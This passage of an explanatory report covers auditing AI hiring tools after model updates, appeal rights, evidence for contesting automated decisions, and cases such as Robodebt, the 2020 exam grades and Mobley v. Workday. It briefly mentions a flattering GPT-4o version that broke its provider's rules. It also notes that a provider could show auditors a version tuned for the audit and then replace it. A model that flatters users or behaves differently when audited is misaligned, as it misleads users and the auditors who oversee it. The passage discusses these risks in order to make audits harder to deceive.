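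An update doesn't trigger a new audit. DCWP's guidance doesn't mention updates or say whether a tool with a new model is still the same tool. The public summary must include the audit date and the date the employer started using the tool, but not the model version. Three of Facchini's four original models were unavailable by June 1, 2026, less than nine months after he tested them. A New York audit done on the day of his tests would have remained valid until September.

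The choice of data can also hide an update. Auditors normally use records of the tool's past decisions, and there are no rules about which period those records should cover. Suppose an audit covers 12 months, with the same number of applicants each month, and the provider updated the model after nine. The tool selected 50% of men all year, but its selection rate for women fell from 45% to 35% after the update. Over the whole year it selected 42.5% of women, so its impact ratio is 0.85 and it passes the four-fifths test, even though the model now in use has a ratio of 0.70 and would fail.

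An audit can combine records from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of job, and a new customer can rely on the result without having contributed any data. The audit may therefore describe both an earlier model and other employers' jobs. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the guidance for ignoring the difference between a vendor's overall ratio and the ratio for each position, which mattered a great deal in the pymetrics data.

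### How well the yearly audit works in practice

Few employers appear to have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that considers its recruiters' opinions more important can conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything, and an outsider can't tell this apart from a violation.

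For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total, and report extensive difficulty locating them. Many of these audits lacked demographic information about some applicants, so a tool that seems to pass the four-fifths test may fail it once those applicants are included.

The city has done little checking of its own. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an investigation by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, who judged enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75%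 never reached DCWP.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported that the agency had more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division, and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but it won't make anyone repeat an audit after an update, because the law doesn't require it.

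### Continuous monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. In the hiring example, this duty would fall on the software firm that sells the CV tool rather than the employer. The firm checks its own product, whereas New York requires an outside auditor.

An update requires a new conformity assessment only if it counts as a substantial modification. None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet, so there is no record of how well the duties work.

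Facchini points out that the firm must monitor the whole system, while the underlying model's developer keeps control of the model. As he reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to the model, so the firm could be in breach because of a change that nobody had to tell it about. He raises this gap for lawmakers to consider and does not claim that any company is breaking the law.

### Auditing models against their providers' own rules

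An outsider who can't get an employer's records can still test whether a provider's models meet its own published standards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to check whether the models comply.

A language model takes one statement from the document, such as an instruction to be optimistic without giving false hope, and generates situations to test it. For example, a student who has failed an exam might ask for encouragement. The model under audit answers, and another language model checks whether the answer complies with the statement. The researchers kept 20 prompts for each of 118 statements, 2,360 in all, and tested 16 models from six companies.

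The main measure uses the provider's own model to judge whether answers follow the provider's rules, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least pass that test. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's score is harder to interpret because it is based on rules that Google researchers published in 2022 for a system called Sparrow. None of the scores measures how often the models comply in everyday use, because the prompts were chosen to produce both good and bad answers.

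The judges also made mistakes. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should help prevent imminent harm but give only general advice and a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, and warn that a provider that trains its models on these scores could teach them the wrong behavior.

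The method suits a model that keeps changing because anyone with API access can run the same prompts after each update. It could have helped with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, which went against OpenAI's published rules. But OpenAI revises those rules frequently, and a provider can update the judge as well as the model under test. A lower score could mean that the model got worse, that the rules became stricter, or that the judge scores differently. To check whether the judge is responsible, an auditor should save the old answers and have the new judge score them again under the old rules. If their score falls, the judge has changed.

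A model could follow every published rule about tone and honesty and still give lower scores to CVs with foreign experience, so compliance with those rules is weak evidence of how it behaves in hiring.

### When to audit again

A regulator can require audits at fixed intervals, continuously, or after particular events. Facchini's design gives a rough idea of the cost of each.

| Schedule | Calls per year for one model | How long an outdated result can stand | What it misses |
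|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 5,400 | Up to a year | Every change between audits |
| Every week, full size | 280,800 | About a week | Changes too small for 5,400 calls to detect |
| Every week, one-tenth size | 28,080 | About a week | All but large changes |
| After each known change | 5,400 per change | Until the new audit is finished | Changes that nobody announces or detects |

A yearly audit is cheap, and a regulator can enforce it by checking the date of the last one. But if an update arrives at a random point in the year, the old result will describe the wrong model for six months on average. An employer that scores 400 CVs a day would process about 73,000 in that time.

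Frequent audits shorten the delay but cost more or detect less. Facchini calculates that 5,400 calls per run gave him an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the elite premium, assuming the calls were independent. With a tenth as many calls, the change would have to be about 0.32 for the same chance of detection, and an auditor would probably have missed the fall in GPT-4.1's premium. Weekly tests at the usual 5% significance level would also raise two or three false alarms a year for each effect. Few employers could pay an outside auditor every week, so most would have to run the tests themselves and lose the independence that New York requires.

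Facchini favours audits after events such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical details that come with a response. This need not cost much more than the yearly system. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year, so one or two extra audits a year might be enough for many models.

This approach works only if somebody knows that the model has changed. A provider may not announce a change, and an employer that would rather not pay for another audit has little reason to look for one. A cheap change alarm like the one described in the previous section catches some unannounced changes, and a yearly audit deadline limits how long the rest can go unnoticed. The best rule is probably to require an audit after every known change and at least once a year. Courts would need a similar rule if they adopted Caputo's proposal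 to defer to agencies that audit their systems. Otherwise, an agency could win deference with an audit of a model it no longer uses.

Under any of these schedules, a provider or vendor could submit a version carefully tuned for the audit and then replace it. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies showing that companies may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it. This is evidence of undisclosed changes, not of attempts to deceive auditors, but a company that can change a model without disclosing it could also deceive an auditor. An auditor can make deception harder by keeping the test cases secret and repeating some of them later, without warning, through an ordinary customer account.

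An employer that wants its audit to remain useful can take the following steps, several of which come from Facchini's advice to organisations:

1. Record the date, the model name requested and the model name in each response. Keep the exact prompts, the cut-off and any rules for rounding, so that nobody later mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.
2. Run the audit twice, a few weeks apart, to measure the normal level of noise.
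3. Write into the report which events will end its validity, and how large a difference will count as a new result.
4. After such an event, repeat the audit at every stage of the decision, including who passes the screen as well as what scores they get.
5. If the difference is too large, withdraw the old report and mark the affected decisions for review, as after a change alarm.

An employer that buys its tool from a software firm may never see the model names or the provider's notices. Its contract has to require the firm to pass them on, or the employer won't know that its audit has expired.

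## Appealing a single decision

Even a sound, recent audit leaves individual results as they were. The applicant who scored 68 after the update, when the old model would have given her 73, needs someone to look at her own case. An appeal that could help her has five steps:

1. The employer tells her that it used an automated system.
2. It gives her reasons for the rejection.
3. It produces a record of how the system reached the result.
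4. A reviewer with the power to overturn the decision examines her case.
5. If the reviewer finds a mistake, she gets a remedy she can use.

An appeal can fail at any of these points. Without notice, she will probably assume that a recruiter preferred somebody else. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute of US states that used algorithms to make decisions and then failed to tell people about the decision, explain it properly or say how to appeal. It also describes a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had received no instructions for appealing, and some complained that the platform never replied.

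A corrected score also does little for the applicant if the employer has already filled the job. The applicant may instead need an interview for the next vacancy or some compensation.

### Contesting a decision and working around it

An employer might tell a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview. This is recourse, which is information about what a person can change about themselves to get a different result next time. Recourse treats the decision as correct. Contestability, by contrast, is the practical ability to have a decision reviewed and changed because it is wrong.

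*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates the difference between seeking recourse and contesting a decision with a bank that refuses a loan. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and wants to know how to become a customer who would. One who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid it. Advice to save more money doesn't help this second applicant, and may lead her to spend a year making up for the bank's mistake.

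An explanation of how the decision came about can serve either purpose. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add a further use they call justification, which means showing that an organisation has good grounds to use the model at all. That is a job for experts, who look at the model's record across all its decisions, so a model can pass their tests and still be wrong about one person.

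Huang and Grote also point out that the two sides have different interests. A bank loses nothing by telling a customer how to qualify next time, but it could lose money and trust by releasing information that exposes a mistake. A deployer may therefore respond to a request for review with advice. Updates make that advice a poor substitute for a review, even for a person willing to follow it. If she is told to complete another internship, the model may have been replaced by the time she finishes.

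### What an explanation can prove

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would let people contest decisions. The most common kind is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". It is easy to produce and understand.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations almost never justify overturning a decision. Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant nearly identical to the rejected woman would have been accepted. If the two deserve the same result, the model must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the other applicant, in which case the rejection was correct.

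The same problem affects LIME, a method that estimates how each piece of information raises or lowers the result in cases close to the person's own. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which sounds absurd. At most, this proves that the model is wrong about some of those nearby cases, and nearly every model makes some errors. The intuition can also be mistaken. A bank has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are alike in every other way.

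Huang and Grote are more hopeful because they hold that a person can contest a decision with evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. An explanation such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" clearly meets this standard. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether the decision was accurate, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A deployer could accept an explanation as grounds for a review and require other evidence to decide the outcome.

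The right explanation is hard to get, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision and the deployer usually picks which one to give. An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that a doctorate would have got him the job, and not mention that being white would have too. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose discrimination case concerned employers that rejected him because of personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, and had reports from earlier jobs showing that it didn't affect his work. The counterfactual useful to him was that better test results would have got him an interview. It would be much less useful to an applicant with the same score but no such reports.

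Giving everyone every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Varying one characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a model might treat a woman of colour the same as a white woman or a man of colour, yet favour a white man over her. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative value, there are seven combinations to check with three characteristics and 1,023 with ten.

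Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Without the limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A case worker is expensive but might be necessary. Behm, for example, knew his own medical history but may not have realised that it mattered to a personality test.

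### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by the deployer's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. In their formulation, the deployer accepts if the estimated probability p(x) is greater than a threshold τ, where x is the information about the person and τ is how sure the deployer wants to be. A deployer that stands by this rule also has to accept the result of applying it correctly.

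The simplest evidence against a decision is that the input x was wrong. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income, but its figures are out of date. A counterfactual explanation would reveal this only if it mentioned her debts. If the bank showed her the file, she would see the error immediately, and the bank could then run the corrected figures through the same model. If the result changes, the bank no longer has a basis for the refusal.

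Someone appealing a decision can also produce evidence the model didn't use. A student flagged for cheating by software might have dated drafts and handwritten notes. In another example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The model may be right about most vegans, but a person has to judge whether Yaojun is an exception.

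The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 accept her. If she deserves to be accepted, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she deserves to be rejected, 30 are. A model picked at random from the group therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the minimum is

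θ = min(share of models that accept, share of models that reject).

The 30% describes how the bank chooses a model, not the probability that this rejection was wrong. It does show that the result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

An employer that rents a language model can't train 100 versions of it, but an update gives the employer two versions to compare. In the hiring example, their scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires models from the same training process that are equally well supported. The provider could reply that the newer model is better. The disagreement should still be enough to trigger a review under Huang and Grote's standard, particularly for an applicant so close to the cut-off.

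### What the record must hold

All this evidence depends on what the deployer kept. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that a review has to establish whether the system followed the relevant rules in one particular case, which an explanation of its inner workings may not reveal. Its example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority rejected the argument that the algorithm had acted on its own. Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that its cheaper seats were selling out and that its price ranges were comparable with earlier years. An investigator can confirm a defence like that only with dated records of prices and sales.

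For a decision by a language model, the record needs at least the following.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can't settle without it |
|---|---|
| Input: the complete CV and everything else the model received about the applicant | Whether the model worked from correct information |
| Version: the model name requested, the name in the response, and the date and time | Whether an update had already changed how the tool scored people |
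| Instructions: the full prompt, the settings and the cut-off | Whether the fault lies in the model or in what the vendor or employer told it to do |
| Output: the model's original answer, and any rounding or conversion afterwards | Whether the model really produced the score of 68 |
| Human involvement: who saw the result, what else they saw, and whether they changed it | Whether a person made the decision, which can also determine the applicant's legal rights |

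In the hiring example, no single organisation holds all of this by default. The software firm has the instructions and the model's response, while the employer has the CV, the cut-off and the recruiter's notes. A contract between them should specify who keeps which records and for how long. California's employment regulations, for example, have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

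Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that keeping thorough records can conflict with data protection, since the records include personal details about people the employer never hired. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the records and delete them once the time for appeals and legal claims has passed.

A model's written reasons don't replace any of these items. If the employer asks a language model in March why it gave a CV 68 points in January, the model generates new text about the CV, which may not describe how it produced the original score.

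### When the version that decided is gone

Aler Tubella and colleagues hold that when a system changes over time, a reviewer should examine the version that made the decision. Where records are incomplete, they suggest running the decision again under observation. Both approaches require the old version to still be available, which a deployer that rents its model can't guarantee.

Suppose the applicant appeals four months after her rejection, and the provider has since retired the model that scored her. The employer runs her CV through the current model, and she scores 74. Neither this score nor a lower one, such as 66, would show whether the original 68 was right, because the employer has made a second decision with a model that may weigh everything differently.

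How much this matters depends on why she is appealing.

| Ground for the appeal | What a reviewer can do once the deciding model is gone |
|---|---|
| The tool had wrong information about her | Confirm the error, but not whether correcting it would have changed her score |
| It missed something important | Judge the new evidence directly, without any model |
| It penalised her for her race or foreign experience | Look for a pattern in saved results, but not change that one detail and run her CV again |
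| Equally good models disagree about her | Compare models that still run, but not include the one that decided |
| The employer broke its own written rule | Check the rule against the record, if the record is complete |

Aler Tubella and colleagues base their main proposal on the last ground. They want organisations to translate their legal and ethical obligations into precise rules before using a system, and to check contested decisions against those rules. For example, an employer could adopt the rule that software alone never rejects someone who meets every listed requirement. A reviewer could then check the applicant's CV, the list and the recruiter's notes, even if the model no longer exists. The method works best for clear rules like this one. A checkable rule that gives foreign experience its proper weight would be much harder to write.

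A deployer that receives a retirement notice should therefore list its open appeals and run any tests those appeals need while the model is still available. It should run each test several times to allow for chance variation. Where possible, it should do the same for borderline cases that are still within the time limit for an appeal.

If the decision can no longer be reproduced, the fairest course is for a person to decide the case afresh, without requiring the applicant to prove what the old model did. The employer chose a model that someone else could withdraw, and the applicant had no say in that choice. The objection is that a fresh decision takes longer than a rerun and that some people would ask for one without good reason. A recruiter might need ten minutes to reassess a CV, but the burden would be heavier for a public agency with thousands of old benefit decisions, so the agency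 has more reason to insist on a model it can keep.

### Who may appeal, and to whom

Lyons and colleagues studied what organisations and individuals expect of an appeal. In 2019, the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, including that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". The researchers analysed the 65 published responses to the proposal that discussed this or related ideas. Most of these responses came from universities and companies, and the researchers warn that their study lacks the views of the vulnerable groups these systems affect most.

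Most respondents wanted AI decisions to be reviewed the way human decisions already are, first by the organisation itself and then by an ombudsman, regulator or court. Internal review is quick, and the organisation can reverse its own decision, but it is judging its own work. Adobe warned that internal reviews could overburden small businesses. Courts are independent but slow and expensive.

They disagreed about what people should be able to challenge. Some wanted to include the system's design, its training data and the role of human staff. Others doubted that an individual could ever show that training data was biased. Several wanted to let advocates or public bodies appeal on someone's behalf, or to let groups bring a joint claim. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to extend the right to people an algorithm might affect in future.

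Several respondents also thought that whoever can influence a decision should be accountable for it. In the hiring example, that would include three organisations. The employer can put the applicant back on the shortlist, the software firm can change its instructions to the model, and Google can change the model itself. If the fault is in the model, the employer can correct her result on appeal but cannot prevent the next faulty result.

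### A second look that can change the result

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people accept being governed by AI only if they can get a "credible second look". A credible second look requires an accessible way to challenge a decision, a reviewer whom people recognise as impartial, and a remedy that corrects the mistake and helps the institution learn from it. The organisation should publish short deadlines, and its silence should not count as a refusal. Its reply should connect the facts of the case to the published criteria. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the outcome depends on it.

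Abiri also warns that an organisation can win public trust with an appeals procedure that changes very little. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board has improved transparency, but its reliance on Meta can limit its independence, access to data and influence on what happens next. If the company decides which cases a reviewer may hear, or can withhold the record, people will learn from appealing that the process is for show.

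A human reviewer doesn't guarantee a real review. The responses that Lyons and colleagues studied mention tired and complacent reviewers, personal bias, and the difficulty of reviewing many decisions by hand. National Australia Bank added that a person who decides a case again may reach a result that nobody can reproduce. A recruiter who sees "68: do not shortlist" may also look for reasons to agree. It would be better for the reviewer to read the CV and record a view before seeing the score.

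An outsider can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether an appeals process works. A rate of 2% could mean that the original decisions were excellent or that reviewers uphold almost any decision. A deployer can find out by mixing cases with known mistakes into the real appeals. If reviewers correct 18 out of 20, the low rate is reassuring, but if they correct only three, the process needs replacing. The deployer should also check what happened after the appeals, including how many applicants who won got an interview.

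### What the law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions if the person consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. When the basis is consent or a contract, the person has an express right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The article doesn't specify how a review should work.

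The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an employer could ask a recruiter to approve every score and claim that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could make the software firm's CV score a decision in its own right, which might give the applicant rights against that firm even though she has never heard of it.

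A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

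This ruling means that a firm that keeps no version history may be unable to comply after an update, because an explanation based on the current model doesn't describe the principles "actually applied" by an older one. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues found this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, too weak to overturn a decision. They argue that the GDPR, read broadly, already gives people access to stronger evidence, including their own data, a chance to test other inputs, and information about how uncertain the result was, but no court ruling they cite goes that far.

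Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even if a person made the final decision. The deployer must provide the explanation, so the applicant would ask the employer. The article gives no right to review, reversal or compensation.

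It is unclear whether the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for hiring tools to December 2027, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 in place. Under the amended Article 113, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the face of the text the right already applies as of December 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, but that argument might not succeed.

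The UK loosened its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer need consent, a contract or specific legal authority for most of these decisions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards apply where no person had "meaningful" involvement, so the outcome of a dispute is likely to depend on what the recruiter did.

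Businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must give notice in advance, explain how it used the technology if someone asks, and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. This gives businesses a practical reason to build an appeals process, but people may not get both an appeal and an opt-out.

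Colorado's 2024 AI Act was written to let people correct wrong data and appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Anyone who plans to rely on the Act should check its current text and effective date.

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act mentions updates. An applicant may be able to learn that software scored her, and why, without learning that the version in use a day earlier would have shortlisted her.

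### How many people appeal

The best-known figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. These plans often require approval before they pay for treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the insurers' reports to the federal government for 2023. The insurers decided nearly 50 million requests and wholly or partly denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned about 306,000 denials in whole or in part, fewer than one in ten.

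The figures show that very few people appeal, even when a denial concerns their health and most appeals succeed. They don't show that four-fifths of all denials were mistaken, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some succeed because their doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time. They also can't show how often AI is wrong, because they don't include whether AI played any part in the original denials.

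Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The platform must first offer an internal complaint procedure, which can't be fully automated. Users can then go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Those totals don't separate automated decisions from human ones, although platforms must tell each user whether they used automation. The bodies' rulings aren't binding, so a platform can refuse to restore a post even if the user wins.

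The effect of a low appeal rate is easy to calculate. If a system wrongly denies N people, a share a of them appeal, and a share s of those appeals succeed, the number corrected is

N × a × s.

Suppose 100,000 people are wrongly denied, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Reviewers correct 8,000 decisions and 92,000 stand, 2,000 for people who appealed and lost and 90,000 for people who never appealed. Reviewers who made no mistakes would correct only 2,000 more, while doubling the share of people who appeal would correct 8,000 more at the same success rate.

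In the earlier example, an update with a 3% flip rate turned 27,000 correct hiring decisions into wrong ones. If appeals were filed and won at the same rates as in insurance, they would correct roughly 2,160 of those decisions and leave 24,840. The number corrected could well be lower in hiring, since a patient knows that an insurer has refused a treatment, while a rejected applicant may not know that there is anything to appeal.

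Clearer notices, simpler forms, and support for people who find the process difficult would help. If a review finds that an update caused a wrong rejection, the deployer can also use its records to find everyone whom that version scored near the cut-off, and reopen their cases without waiting for more appeals.

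## Challenging the rule behind many decisions

A successful appeal usually changes the result only for the person who brought it. The rule that produced the mistake stays in use for later applicants. An organisation that reopens old cases without waiting for appeals does more than an appeal requires.

An organisation may have a financial reason to leave a faulty rule in place. Suppose the rule charges 100,000 people $1,000 each, and reviewers cancel 8,000 of the charges. The organisation loses $8 million and keeps $92 million. If it fought one of those appeals up to a higher court and lost, the ruling could cost it the full $100 million. Giving in to the few people who complain saves it money and keeps the higher court from judging the rule itself.

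Changing the rule takes someone who can make the organisation answer for all the decisions together. Governments in Australia and England have each had to abandon an automated rule after such a challenge. In both cases, the software applied a formula that officials had written, so challengers could say exactly which step of the calculation they objected to. People challenging a language model usually can't do this, because its behaviour comes from training.

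### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed back welfare payments through a scheme the public came to call Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, examined how it worked and reported in July 2023. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a year. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who disagreed had to find old payslips or bank statements.

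Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she received benefits in the second half. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she received benefits, and calculate a debt.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an income average didn't prove a debt, and that the department had to prove the debt rather than leave the recipient to disprove it. The department accepted such rulings but kept averaging other people's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, but a loss there would have produced a published ruling. First-level decisions were private, so people who later received demands had no way of knowing that the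 same argument had already won.

Test litigation, in which lawyers pick a case to get a ruling on the rule itself, ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid supported two people who sued in the Federal Court in 2019. After the first, Madeleine Masterton, went to court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The department also recalculated the debt of the second, Deanna Amato, but the government had already taken her tax refund, so the court still had to decide her claim for interest on that money. In November 2019, about 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government conceded, and the court declared that her debt had no valid basis.

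In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government agreed to refunds and A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, attribute this outcome to lawsuits combined with complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, and inquiries by the Ombudsman and the Senate.

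The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important points of law or policy. A deployer could similarly sort the appeals it loses by model version and reason for losing. If 12 of the 15 successful appeals after an update concern foreign experience, the employer should examine how the tool treats such experience, including for people who never appealed.

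### The 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. For each subject, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to submit the grade that teachers expected each student to get and the student's rank within the school. Ofqual worried that teachers would be too generous, so it used a formula to decide how many of each grade a school should get. The formula relied mainly on the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well its current students had done in previous exams. The ranking then determined who received which grade. In a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade, the formula could leave no top grade for even an outstanding student.

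On August 13, Ofqual published the A-level results, which decide most university places. The formula lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. It left teachers' grades unchanged for classes of five or fewer, which were more common in private schools. Ofqual released these figures and a long technical report the same day, so critics didn't have to prove what the rule did.

Individual appeals offered little help. Students couldn't appeal directly, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as a data error. On August 15, Ofqual published rules that would have let schools rely on mock exam results, but it withdrew the rules within hours. The formula had lowered about 280,000 grades, and universities were already filling their places.

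Students protested, members of the governing party objected, and campaigners threatened to take Ofqual to court. Scotland had reversed similar results on August 11. On August 17, four days after results day, Ofqual announced that every student would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

The reversal could happen that fast because the teachers' grades still existed. They were a complete second set of results, made by people who knew the students, and Ofqual only had to substitute them for the formula's results. Without them, the government could have withdrawn the formula but would have had no replacement grades until schools had assessed everyone again.

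The replacement grades were also unfair, because students whose teachers had graded cautiously lost out to those whose teachers had been generous. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter to well over a third. Some students had lost a university place before the grades changed, and not all of them got it back that year.

An employer that lets a model score every CV has no second set of results. It could create one by having recruiters score applicants near the cut-off without seeing the model's score, and keeping their scores on file. This would reduce the savings that led the employer to buy the tool, but the employer could then correct the most likely mistakes within days.

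### One vendor and many employers

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco, is testing whether job applicants can join together to challenge a private vendor's AI tools. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected for all of them. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

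US anti-discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, in July 2024 the court relied on this definition and on a 1984 ruling that an agent can be liable when an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Judge Rita Lin saw no meaningful difference between delegating it to software and delegating it to a person. She reasoned that if the law treated them differently, an employer could delegate discrimination to a program whose maker would escape liability. She added that many software vendors would not count as agents, because employers have delegated no such function to them.

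A program that only applies an employer's own criteria is a tool, but Mobley alleges that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. On this theory, the software firm in the hiring example could be liable for its CV scores. Google would be harder to hold liable because it supplied a general-purpose model that the firm turned into a hiring tool.

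In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the vendor's liability under that law rests on its own conduct, whether or not its customer broke the law. Applicants outside California can also rely on it because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin rejected some additions on procedural grounds, including a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans.

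### Why the claim has to be collective

The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. They must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

One rejected applicant can rarely show a rule's effect, because the evidence appears only when somebody combines many people's results. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of younger applicants and 34% of older ones. In a sample of 100 from each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. In a sample of 10,000 from each group, the same gap is almost nine standard errors, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

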